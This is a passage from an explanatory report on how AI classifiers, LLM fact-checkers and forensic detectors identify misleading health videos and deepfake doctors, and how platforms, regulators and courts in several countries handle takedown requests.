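A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Li, Chiam and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos*, describe one that works in five steps:

1. It cuts the video into eight-second clips and keeps three frames per second, which gives 24 frames and a slice of sound per clip.
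2. One neural network turns the frames into lists of numbers that represent shapes and movement. Another does the same for the sound.
3. A small extra network decides how much weight the picture and the sound should get in each clip. If the soundtrack is only faint music, for example, the picture should count for more.
4. The program combines the weighted numbers, follows them from clip to clip, and adds numbers that represent text such as the caption, hashtags and username.
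5. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the video is false.

During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It never uses medical research. It can learn that false videos tend to have a certain vocabulary, pace or kind of music, but not what metformin does.

*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a search for evidence. Its system first compares each frame and any text on it with the next frame, then keeps the frames around the biggest changes. In the invented turmeric video, it would have a good chance of keeping the frame where "11.2 → 5.4 in 14 days" appears. One LLM then looks for contradictions within the video, while another searches the web. A small trained classifier weighs their answers and gives the verdict.

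The researchers tested the system on two widely used collections. FakeSV contains Chinese short videos, and FakeTT contains English-language TikTok videos about events that the fact-checking site Snopes covered.

| System | Accuracy on FakeSV | Accuracy on FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' full system | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| The same system without the web-searching model | 79.9% | 80.3% |
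| ExMRD, the best earlier system | 84.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| Always giving the more common answer | 56.1% | 66.9% |

Searching for evidence added about six percentage points, but the small classifier also corrected some verdicts without any search of its own. On FakeSV, both LLMs agreed 212 times that a video was true. The classifier overruled them in 95 of those cases and was right in 65. Luo and colleagues wanted it to learn patterns specific to each dataset, such as wording and platform data. These patterns raise the score on that dataset but may be useless on another platform or against a new kind of sales pitch.

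### Judging long medical videos from shortened transcripts

Long transcripts take a lot of computation to process, so developers often shorten them first. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested how this affects the model's verdict. The study used 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about alternative medicine, COVID-19, cancer treatment, HPV vaccines and the flavouring monosodium glutamate. One of the researchers had labelled 64 false and potentially harmful, and 10 medically sound.

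The same LLM judged every video four times, always with its title and description but with a different version of the transcript.

| Version of the transcript | False videos caught (of 64) | Sound videos passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 63 | 4 | 90.5% |
| Sentences that another LLM picked out as medical, with some context | 55 | 6 | 82.4% |
| Passages that a search program picked out as relevant | 50 | 7 | 77.0% |
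| Summary by another LLM | 32 | 8 | 54.1% |

When given a summary, the model missed half of the false videos. Wake and colleagues found that summaries lost most of the speakers' casual hesitations and much of their emotional language, while institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. The summary of a rambling sales talk could therefore read like a hospital leaflet. That would plausibly explain the missed videos, but the researchers didn't test it by putting the lost phrases back.

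They conclude that the full transcript works best, which is true if the main concern is missing a false video. But a program that called every video false would have judged 86.5% of the videos correctly, only three fewer than the model did with the full transcript. The model also wrongly called six of the ten accurate videos false. Averaging the success rates for false and accurate videos, so that both kinds count equally, gives 69% for the full transcript, 73% for the medical sentences, 74% for the retrieved passages and 65% for the summaries. With only ten accurate videos, the differences between the top three mean little. It is clearer that shortening the text made the model more likely to call a video accurate, whether or not it was.

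In eight videos that a researcher checked by hand, the version with only medical sentences had kept just 23% of the relevant sentences. Extracting claims before checking them can therefore lose much of the relevant content. The model still caught most of the false videos, perhaps because many could be identified from their titles and descriptions.

Clinicians' labels provide a better test for short videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model that Balloli and colleagues tested, identified whether a video contained inaccurate information with 84.2% accuracy on the 336 TikTok videos about pregnancy they collected. Always answering "accurate" would have scored 59.4%. The numbers of views, likes and followers did not correlate strongly with whether a video was accurate.

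The team also tried general safety filters, which companies use to block harmful conversations. One flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

### Marking the misleading part

*A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GroundLie360, a collection of 2,044 videos marked to show what is wrong and where, since a verdict on a whole video doesn't tell a fact-checker where to look. The videos are all under five minutes long and come from Snopes fact-checks, and 1,049 of them are false. Annotators sorted the problems into six types: false titles, false speech, misleading edits, computer-made or altered images, text that contradicts the picture, and text that the picture doesn't support. They then marked the words, the moments or the area of the screen responsible.

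More than 60% of the false videos had two types of problem, usually a false statement and a mismatch between the words and the picture. False speech typically took up less than half of the video. These patterns support checking the words and the picture separately and then comparing them, as a fact-checker would have to do with the turmeric video.

Yang and colleagues built a program called FakeMark that asks AI models a series of questions about a video's title, speech and picture. It needs no training on the collection, but it was only 62.9% accurate at separating true videos from false ones. Two trained classifiers scored 71.5% and 76.1% on a smaller test set. FakeMark did much worse at finding the misleading part. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

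| What FakeMark had to mark | F1 |
|---|---|
| False words in the title | 0.40 |
| False words in the speech | 0.12 |
| Text that the picture doesn't support | 0.18 |
| Text that contradicts the picture | 0.09 |
| Moments with computer-made or altered images | 0.17 |
| Moments with misleading edits | 0.02 |

Some of this is because errors accumulate. If FakeMark first classifies a video as true, it never checks for the false part. It also used small models, GPT-4o-mini and InternVL-8B, and processed only 16 frames at a time, so current models would probably do better. But the order of difficulty is still informative. FakeMark did best on a short written title and badly where the meaning depended on comparing words with pictures.

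Matos and colleagues' transcript-based model found about four in ten of the false passages in Brazilian political videos. They suggest adding pictures and sound next, but GroundLie360 shows that this would not be a simple improvement.

### Performance on unseen topics

A classifier trained on news about wars and elections may have learned to rely on clues that don't work for health videos. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of logos in *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection*. In political news, a logo often means that a video comes from an established broadcaster. In health advertising, almost every video shows a product logo, whether its claims are true or false.

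Their program, DOCTOR, tries to avoid such shortcuts in two ways. During training, it blends the numbers for sound and picture in random proportions:

**blend = θ × sound + (1 − θ) × picture**

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program pushes its separate versions of the sound and picture towards these blends, so that it learns to use both rather than just the easier one. It also adds random noise to the numbers and learns to remove it, which should preserve the main content and discard details such as logos.

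The researchers then tested each program on topics left out of its training. On health videos, DOCTOR was right 83.7% of the time on FakeSV and 85.3% on FakeTT. The best competing programs scored 81.4% and 84.2%, and a method designed for still pictures and text scored 69.9% and 52.7%. Politics was among the hardest topics for DOCTOR, at 77.2% and 70.3%.

These results suggest that a classifier can be useful on health videos without having trained on any. They don't show how much accuracy it loses, because Guo and colleagues report no score for health videos when training includes them. DOCTOR did better on unseen health videos in FakeTT than on that collection as a whole, where it scored 78.9%, so health stories may be easier to classify there. The health videos are also news stories, which differ from videos of a friendly presenter selling capsules.

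### How much of this concerns health, and does the picture help?

Only two of the six collections in these tests are entirely about health, and those two contain 410 videos in total. VESV, which Li and colleagues assembled from TikTok, covers COVID-19 and cancer along with climate change and technology.

| Collection | Videos | Health content | Best accuracy above | Always giving the more common answer |
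|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese YouTube videos | 74 | All | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| TikTok pregnancy videos | 336 | All | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| VESV | 603 | Some | 80.4% | 53.7% |
| FakeTT | 1,991 | One topic among several | 86.6% | 66.9% |
| GroundLie360 | 2,044 | General news | 76.1% | 51.3% |
| FakeSV | 3,654 | One topic among several | 85.6% | 56.1% |

None of these studies tested whether the visuals add anything to the transcript. The Japanese study used only text. Balloli and colleagues gave their models written descriptions of the visuals together with the speech and on-screen text, but don't report results without the descriptions.

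Li and colleagues came closest by testing their program with some of the channels removed. With the picture alone, it had a macro F1 of 0.75 on both FakeTT and VESV. Adding sound raised the score to 0.77, adding text instead raised it to 0.78, and using all three gave 0.80. Sound and text therefore improve on the picture alone, but without a test on text alone, it is unclear what the picture contributes.

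A score of 0.75 from pictures alone is surprisingly high, since a picture rarely shows whether a claim is true. The program has probably learned how people who make false videos tend to film and edit them. Zarei and colleagues found similar patterns in health advice, where professional titles, slides and charts often accompanied frightening language and sales links. Such clues might help find videos worth checking, but they would also count against an honest doctor who uses slides and charts.

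A proper test would run one model on the transcripts of several hundred health videos, then on the same transcripts with the video frames. It would need plenty of videos like the turmeric one, in which the picture changes the meaning of harmless words, because the picture might add nothing to an ordinary lecture to camera.

### Forensic detectors, watermarks and signed histories

Checking whether footage is synthetic requires different tools, called forensic detectors, which examine the video for traces of how it was made. Some look for faint patterns that AI generators leave in the fine detail of an image. Others check whether movement between frames is natural, or use general-purpose image models to compare frames with real and AI-made examples. A newer group uses AI models that handle both images and language, and many of these also explain their results.

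Other methods depend on the tool that made the video leaving a mark in it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound as an AI tool generates them. People don't notice the changes, but SynthID's detection software can recognise the pattern.

C2PA is a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. Cameras and editing programs that follow the standard attach a cryptographically signed record of how they made or changed a file. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

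| Method | What a positive result shows | What the lack of one leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic detector | The footage resembles AI-made examples, with some probability | The generator may be new, or copying may have erased the traces |
| SynthID | A tool that uses SynthID very probably made or altered at least part of the file | Another tool may have made it, or the mark may have become unreadable |
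| Valid C2PA record | The signer attached this history, and the file still matches it | The file may never have had a record, or may have lost it during sharing |

Full Fact's two videos of supposed doctors wearing weight-loss patches show the limits of watermarks. One carried Google's watermark, which was strong evidence that AI had made it. The other apparently had no watermark, but that doesn't show that its doctor was real.

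A watermark also doesn't show how much of a video is synthetic. A real doctor who uses an AI tool to tidy up the background could end up with a marked file. A C2PA record can make this clearer by listing the changes, but only if the signer is honest and the tools record them all.

None of these methods tests the medical claim. Someone could use a camera that signs its recordings to film themselves recommending lime juice for kidney stones, and the file would have a flawless history. If someone altered a doctor's lecture, however, the doctor could use a signed original to show which version came from the camera. The proposal to sign X-rays when they are taken rests on the same idea.

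### Detectors on shared and partly altered videos

Forensic detectors often do very well on the video collections their developers use. Researchers usually report a detector's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen AI-made video a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

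*DF26* (2026) tested two detectors that analyse movement. Their AUCs were 0.94 and 0.92 on an older collection, but fell to 0.50 and 0.63 on videos from generators the detectors hadn't seen. Videos generated from a starting picture were harder to detect than those generated from a written description. This is a problem for doctors, because their photographs are easy to find and could be used as starting pictures.

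Sharing a video can also make it harder to judge, because platforms compress videos to save space, and people download, crop and repost them. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with 10,000 videos, 70% of them wholly or partly AI-made. They simulated reposting with compression settings measured on real uploads to six platforms, then tested 18 detectors. The table shows the AUCs of three detectors under increasingly hard conditions.

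| Detector | Older collection | New videos before reposting | The same videos after repeated reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, which looks for fine patterns | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL, which explains its verdict in words | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| D3, which measures changes between frames | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

WaveRep performed well on videos from new generators, but compression removed the patterns it relies on. Skyra-RL's performance fell more when the generators and subjects changed than when videos were reposted. D3's performance varied little across these conditions but was never good.

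AUC can also be a poor guide to how a detector would perform in use. Liu and colleagues therefore set each detector to flag only 1% of real videos and counted how many AI-made ones it caught. WaveRep did best with 14%, and D3 caught about 1%, hardly more than chance. At its normal setting, D3 caught 74% of the AI-made videos but wrongly flagged 44% of the real ones. It was especially likely to flag real recordings with camera faults common in phone videos, such as a lens that keeps losing focus.

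The researchers also tested partly altered clips, using AI to change the lighting in some real videos, replace a person in others and add new footage to the end of others. The extended videos were the hardest for both WaveRep and D3, perhaps because so much of each video is genuine. Ivy-xDetector, a language-based detector, was good at recognising changed lighting and replaced people but did little better than chance on the extended videos. A detector's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect a particular kind of alteration.

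The test leaves out the alteration that matters most for doctors, in which real footage is given new speech and matching lip movements, as happened with Karan Rajan's podcast interview and David Taylor-Robinson's lecture. The 10,000 videos have no sound, and none of the edits changed what a speaker appeared to say. More than half of the source videos show subjects such as crime, disasters and war, not someone talking to a camera. Detectors might do better on fake doctors if they could also analyse the voice, but this test can't show whether they would.

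Two other studies from 2026 also found that sharing affects detectors unevenly. *SynthForensics* (2026), which uses videos of people, found that heavy compression changed which detector performed best. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated the sharing of videos based on 150 real events. One detector's score fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while another's rose from 59.9% to 62.3%. Detectors built on language models became increasingly likely to label videos "real". A "real" label from such a detector is very weak evidence that a widely shared video is genuine.

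All these tests imitate sharing, whereas Deepfake-Eval-2024 collected deepfakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), freely available detectors lost about half their AUC on these deepfakes, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The deepfakes are now two years old, but the result makes it harder to blame the poor scores on artificial test conditions.

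A platform has an advantage over outside fact-checkers here, because it receives the file as the user uploaded it, before its own compression. That file may already be a copy of a copy, but it will usually retain more traces than the version a journalist can download. The platform can also look for watermarks and signed records before its own processing removes them. (The next section covers when it has to tell viewers what it finds.)

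Liu and colleagues expect detectors to improve if developers train them on compressed videos and combine several kinds of evidence. But they point out that no detector could identify generated video that matched real video in every respect. In the longer term, they hope for a watermark so closely tied to the generation process that removing it would ruin the picture. Such a watermark would help only with generators whose makers adopted it.

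### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if most of the videos it checked were sound. Two measures matter here. Sensitivity is the share of misleading videos that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound videos that it passes. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on prevalence, the share of videos that mislead:

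**share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows its expected results on 1,000 videos if 12% are misleading, about the rate SIMODS fact-checkers found in their YouTube sample, and if only 1% are.

| | 12% mislead | 1% mislead |
|---|---|---|
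| Misleading videos | 120 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 108 | 9 |
| Sound videos | 880 | 990 |
| False alarms | 88 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 55% | 8% |

The detector gives the right answer for 90% of videos in both cases. But when misleading videos are rare, false alarms from the huge number of accurate ones far outnumber the correct alarms, as they did for the radiologists looking for fake X-rays.

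Few of the systems above are as good as this imaginary one. On FakeTT, Luo and colleagues' system caught 82% of the false videos and wrongly flagged 11% of the true ones. If it performed equally well where 12% of videos were misleading, about half of its alarms would be correct. The Japanese model with full transcripts caught 98% but also flagged six of the ten accurate videos. If 12% of videos were misleading, only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, although ten videos are too few for a precise estimate.

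The same calculation applies to synthetic video. If 1% of videos were AI-made and WaveRep performed as it did in the test of reposted clips, about one in eight of the videos it flagged would be AI-made, and it would miss 86% of the AI-made videos.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few misleading videos. If 1% of videos are misleading, raising the imaginary detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of its alarms that are correct only from 8% to 9%. Raising its specificity from 90% to 99% would increase that share to 48%. Developers who want software to act without human review should therefore report how many misleading videos it catches at a very low rate of false alarms, as Liu and colleagues recommend for AI-made videos.

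A detector that is too unreliable to remove videos can still save fact-checkers time. At 12% prevalence, fact-checkers who watched only the 196 flagged videos would see 108 of the 120 misleading ones, miss the other 12, and skip about 80% of the viewing. They would still have to check each claim against medical evidence.

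## Labels, removal and the law

Fact-checkers can show that a claim is false, and software can find signs that a video is AI-made, but neither can take the video down. A doctor impersonated in a video therefore usually starts with the platform's report form. Regulators and courts can also act, but they are slower and are most effective against sellers whose name and address are known.

### The advertisement Divya Perumal couldn't report

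In early May 2026, a member of the public sent Divya Perumal, an eye specialist in Auckland, a link to a Facebook advertisement. The advertisement appeared to show the journalist Mike McRoberts interviewing her on television. The fake Perumal claimed to have developed a treatment that restores eyesight, and accused doctors of running a cartel that hid cheap cures. Perumal thinks the makers took the footage from her clinic's YouTube channel, which carries educational videos for colleagues.

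In *Deepfake eye scam a ‘public safety risk’*, McRoberts says she contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe, Google's service for flagging dangerous websites, the company hosting the seller's site and two professional bodies. She thought only Meta could make a difference, but its process required the address of a Facebook post, which the advertisement didn't have. It seemed to be a "dark ad", which appears only in the feeds of people the advertiser has chosen.

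Perumal still had not got the deepfake advertisement removed a month later, when Jones (2026) reported on the case in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*. She told him that Meta's automated forms suit copyright complaints, not deepfakes. She also suspects that the advertiser targeted elderly people with eye disease. If so, she would rarely see the advertisement herself and would have to rely on strangers for screenshots.

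Banks seem to have protected Perumal's patients better than any report did. An elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma, which permanently destroys sight, tried to buy the product, but her bank refused the payment. After such refusals, the sellers pressed patients for their card details, saying they had reserved the item for a limited time. Perumal knows of nobody who used the product and isn't sure it exists.

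Pelley (2026), in the CBC report *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, found that Canadian doctors, too, still had no clear way to get such videos taken down. Roberts (2026), in *Deepfakes of well-known Montreal doctor raising alarm*, described fakes of François Marquis, who runs a hospital's critical care department. *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026), from the Montreal Chinese-language news site 华侨网, adds that an angry customer came into the intensive care unit to demand a refund for a medicine that had never arrived. Marquis reported the videos to Quebec's medical college and the police, but felt he could do little else except speak out.

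Large companies can struggle to reach Meta too. The New Zealand bank Westpac tried four ways to report a deepfake advertisement for an investment scam and never got a reply, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Westpac wants more protection by Meta*. The advertisement eventually disappeared, possibly because the financial regulator intervened.

### Who decides, and what a person can appeal

The best account of how Meta handles such reports comes from a gambling case. In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting a game. The post had more than 600,000 views and over 50 user reports. One person reported it and then appealed, but neither the report nor the appeal reached a human reviewer. That person then went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta removed the post only after the Board picked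 the case.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* explains why ordinary reviewers couldn't have removed the video under Meta's rule against impersonation scams. Only specialist teams could apply that rule, because Meta wanted to be sure that the celebrity hadn't really endorsed the product. Meta had also disabled the paid version of the post for breaking its advertising rules, but this didn't trigger a check of the original, which stayed up.

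The Oversight Board told Meta to let ordinary reviewers act on clear signs of manipulation, such as speech that doesn't match the lips. Meta replied in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that it was assessing whether this was feasible and building tools to match celebrities' faces. When it replied, in August 2025, specialists still made the decisions. In February 2026, the Integrity Institute (2026) criticised Meta for not treating a faked likeness as a harm in itself. It was commenting on another Board case, about sexualised AI impersonation, in which several people had also reported the content without reaching a human reviewer.

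A doctor in Perumal's position has even less to appeal, because if she can't submit a report through the form, Meta never makes a decision she could challenge.

### What the platforms' rules cover

The table gives the main rules in brief. Meta's are those that the Oversight Board quoted in 2025.

| | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Creators must label AI-made content | Users must disclose realistic AI-made or altered video and sound | Creators must disclose realistic AI-made or altered content |
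| Impersonation | Bans content that harmfully misleads or impersonates | Bans fake personas and posing as a famous person in order to defraud | Bans posing as another person, including in fake AI endorsements |
| Medical claims | Bans misinformation that could cause significant harm | Removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm | Bans certain claims that contradict health authorities and risk serious harm |
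| Adverts | Bans misleading claims | Bans using a famous person's image and misleading tactics as bait | Bans impersonating public figures to deceive |

Meta's medical rule is the narrowest. The harm from replacing metformin with turmeric builds up over months, so a reviewer might not consider it "imminent", as the rule requires. Meta's advertising rule protects famous people, and Perumal wasn't famous. Its ban on fake personas could cover her double or an invented doctor, but a reviewer would need evidence of a scam.

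The rules on labels are easy to break without consequences. Only 16.5% of AI-made misleading posts in the SIMODS study had a visible label. A label doesn't make impersonation acceptable, and it may leave a false claim in circulation. Full Fact found that a deepfake of the British television doctor Hilary Jones was still on Facebook in late 2025 with a fact-checking label.

### Tools that search for a person's face

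YouTube has a tool that lets people look for fakes of themselves. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) describes a pilot from March. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reports that the company began opening the tool to all eligible users over 18 in May.

A doctor who signs up provides a government ID and a short video of their face. Software looks for that face in newly uploaded videos and lists possible matches, which may include genuine clips. The doctor reviews the matches and can request removal through a privacy complaint. YouTube decides on each request, taking into account whether the video is parody or satire.

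The tool checks each new upload once, so it won't find older fakes. It also matches only faces, although YouTube planned to add voices during 2026. Someone who hears a clone of their voice can still file a privacy complaint without signing up, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026). YouTube told Axios that creators had asked it to remove relatively few of the videos the tool found. Harmful fakes may be rarer than doctors fear, but the early users were mostly well-known creators, whose experience may differ from doctors'.

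Meta runs the search itself instead of giving people a list. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* describes software that converts a public figure's Facebook and Instagram photos into numbers representing the face, then compares them with faces in suspected scams. Meta removes the content if it confirms misuse. This could catch a dark ad that the impersonated person never sees. But Marquis doesn't use social media, so Meta would have no profile photos of him. The system also checks faces only in ads it has already flagged as suspicious.

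Facebook gives creators a separate tool for finding copies of their videos. According to Ammon News' *Facebook makes it easier for creators to report impersonators*, as of March 2026 the tool matched duplicated footage, not a person's likeness. It would therefore not detect a newly generated scene.

### What "98% removed proactively" leaves out

When Science Feedback asked TikTok about fake doctors, the company pointed to its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2025. Of the content it removed for harmful misinformation, it had removed more than 98% before anyone reported it. The calculation is:

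**proactive removal rate = posts removed before a report ÷ all posts removed × 100**

This formula leaves out posts that TikTok never removed. Suppose 10,000 videos break the misinformation rule and TikTok removes 1,000 of them, 980 before anyone reports them. Its rate is 98%, but 9,000 videos are still online. If it then removes another 500 after user reports, the rate falls to 65% (980 ÷ 1,500), even though fewer violating videos remain. A platform that wrongly rejects reports can therefore score better than one that accepts them. TikTok at first rejected the reports about deepfakes of David Taylor-Robinson, and during that time those reports couldn't lower its score.

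People may also have watched a post before it was "proactively" removed. The number of views a post gets before removal would be a better guide to harm, as would a regular check of a random sample of posts, including those that TikTok's software has passed.

Outside counts make removal look less effective, though the best one covers financial scams on Facebook. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* tracked fraudulent pages that targeted Canadians in April 2025. Meta had removed 41% of them by the morning of 24 April and 55% by the end of the day. Slightly altered versions often reappeared.

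Large removal totals have a similar weakness. Meta removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators in 2025, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%, according to eWeek's *Meta Boosts Creator Protection on Facebook*. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer fakes or because people had given up reporting them. The total also excludes accounts that feature invented doctors, such as those Maldita.es found on Facebook in 2026, because they don't impersonate a real person.

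### United States: stronger on advertising than on impersonation

A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. It covers testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-made ones. A business that knew or should have known that a testimonial was fake can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule is consistent with the National Advertising Division's view that an avatar can't have used a product.

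The rule covers an invented patient more clearly than an invented doctor, because it deals with the experiences of customers and celebrities. A fictional endocrinologist who recommends an app without claiming to have used it may fall outside the rule. The general US ban on deceptive advertising still applies, and the FTC expects health claims to rest on sound scientific evidence. NextMed, an American telehealth company that the FTC could find, agreed in July 2025 to pay $150,000 to settle FTC charges that included fake reviews and misleading weight-loss claims.

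Federal law gives impersonated doctors less protection. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, but it doesn't cover non-intimate deepfakes of doctors. The proposed NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses more generally.

California has come closest to a specific law on doctor deepfakes. Its AB 489, signed in October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), bars AI systems and their advertising from using terms such as "M.D." to suggest falsely that a licensed professional is behind them (Orrick, 2025). Licensing boards enforce the law and can seek injunctions. It mainly suits chatbots that pose as doctors. It doesn't fully cover advertisements that use a synthetic doctor to sell a product (Institute for Health Policy and Leadership, 2026).

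SB 1146 would have filled that gap by requiring anyone who created an advertisement for a health product to disclose a digital replica of a real person or a synthetic performer, including an invented doctor. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1146*, the attorney general, a district attorney, or a real person whose likeness or voice the advertiser had used without consent could sue. That committee had received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 36–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146* (2026).

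The Assembly Appropriations Committee then stopped the bill by holding it on 13 August. GovBuddy's *SB 1146* (2026) still listed it as waiting for a vote two days later. But the session closed on 31 August, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), and unfinished bills don't carry over into California's next two-year session. SB 1146 is therefore almost certainly dead, and its supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

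New York has had a more general law since June 2026. It requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in ads for any product or service, but the fines start at only $1,000.

### European Union: a right to an answer

The Digital Services Act (DSA) would have given Perumal more options. It requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to tell them the decision. Someone who disagrees has at least six months to complain to the platform, and can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

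An EU report should normally give the exact location of the content. To find a dark ad, a doctor can search the public archive of advertisements that the largest platforms must keep, which also includes ads that stopped running within the past year.

Platforms must also publish their reasons for removing content. TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), for example, covers a post that the company removed in May for misinformation after its own investigation. The rule it cites applies "no matter the intent of the person posting it", so moderators do not have to prove that the person lied.

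The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to public health, but it doesn't make false health claims illegal in themselves. The EU's disinformation code adds commitments such as cutting off advertising money for disinformation. The code became part of the DSA system in July 2025, but it is still voluntary, and X left it in 2023.

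The AI Act adds two labelling duties, both due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies that make AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the output, and anyone who publishes deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose that the content is artificial. In late 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies extra time to add the marks for generators already on the market, but it didn't propose delaying the disclosure duty.

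The publisher's duty might not cover an invented doctor. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic. "Dr. Isabela Navarro" doesn't resemble any particular existing person, though a regulator could argue that a realistic consulting room is enough to meet the definition. The generator's duty to mark its output covers her either way, because it doesn't depend on this definition.

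An older food law may be more useful. It bans health claims about foods and supplements if they refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. The ban applies whether the doctor is real, deepfaked or invented, so a regulator doesn't need to establish how the seller made the video.

### The United Kingdom and India

Britain kept the food rule when it left the EU, so the advertisement in which Taylor-Robinson seemed to recommend a probiotic would probably have been unlawful even if he had really recommended it. It is also a crime in Britain to pose as a registered doctor. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025) reports that, after Full Fact's investigation, critics argued that people who make deepfakes of doctors should face prosecution too.

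The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including fraud. It also created an offence of knowingly sending a false message with intent to cause harm. Someone who sincerely believes that turmeric cures diabetes wouldn't be guilty, and a seller who knows the claim is false could argue that the aim was money, not harm. The Act doesn't generally require platforms to remove lawful health misinformation seen by adults.

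In India, the heart surgeon Devi Shetty went to court over deepfakes that promoted cures for diabetes and high blood pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred the accounts from using his name, image, voice and likeness. An earlier order had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts behind them. Disclosure matters most when the seller is anonymous, although the details may turn out to be false. A less prominent doctor might not be able to afford the case.

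### What the American Medical Association wants

In spring 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for laws and company policies on fakes of physicians. AMA's *AI-Generated Deepfakes* proposes four main protections:

- **Consent:** Anyone who uses a physician's identity in AI-made content needs specific permission, which the physician can withdraw if circumstances change. A general clause in an employment contract isn't enough.
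- **Labelling:** AI-made content that shows a physician must have a plain label and a digital watermark.
- **Takedown:** Platforms, hospitals and AI companies must provide quick ways to report and remove health deepfakes, with set deadlines for escalating a complaint.
- **A federal enforcer:** One agency should investigate, seek penalties, order corrections and publish a yearly report on takedowns.

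The American Medical Association (AMA) framework has no legal force, but the AMA's Shannon Curtis told Narang that the organisation wants it to lead to legal duties enforced by an agency such as the FTC (Narang, 2026, *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*).

For Perumal, a reporting route designed for deepfakes would help if it accepted a screenshot instead of a web address. The AMA also says physicians shouldn't have to monitor platforms themselves. YouTube's tool doesn't meet that standard, because doctors must sign up and check the matches.

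Most of the framework doesn't apply to invented doctors, because there is no real person whose identity could be stolen or who could refuse consent. Driver's *Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads* describes one such doctor, a non-existent Auckland orthopaedic surgeon who had supposedly developed a device for joint pain. One line of the framework does apply, a request that platforms and others stop AI-made content from using health professional titles. Read literally, it would also stop the Mayo Clinic's avatar, which a real surgeon had approved, from being called "Doctor". A ban on false or unauthorised titles would be better.

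The Auckland surgeon's advertisements came from an international network. A US agency would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous seller abroad, but it could put more pressure on the platform that takes the seller's money. The AMA wants platforms to keep records of how people made, changed and distributed a fake. A platform could record who paid for an advertisement, but it often can't know which outside tool made the video.

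The framework does almost nothing about a real doctor who sincerely tells patients to replace metformin with turmeric, because that doctor has consented to the use of their own face and no AI is involved. Medical boards, advertising law and the platforms' misinformation rules would have to deal with the claim. Because the framework protects only physicians, a law based on it might also leave out other professionals whose names sell products, such as pharmacists and nurses.

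### Free speech, parody and wrongful removal

The main free speech objection is that governments shouldn't decide which medical opinions people may express, especially since accepted evidence can change. In the United States, the First Amendment protects many false statements, so a general ban on health misinformation would probably fail in court. But US courts don't protect misleading commercial speech, including advertising. The Oversight Board treated the Ronaldo video as commercial speech, which international human rights standards allow platforms to restrict more readily than political debate.

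Laws that cover only advertising would be easier to defend but would miss many fake doctors. Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found weren't openly selling anything. Rules against impersonation can cover some of these accounts without anyone having to judge their medical claims, because an account can deceive people about who is speaking even when its advice is sound.

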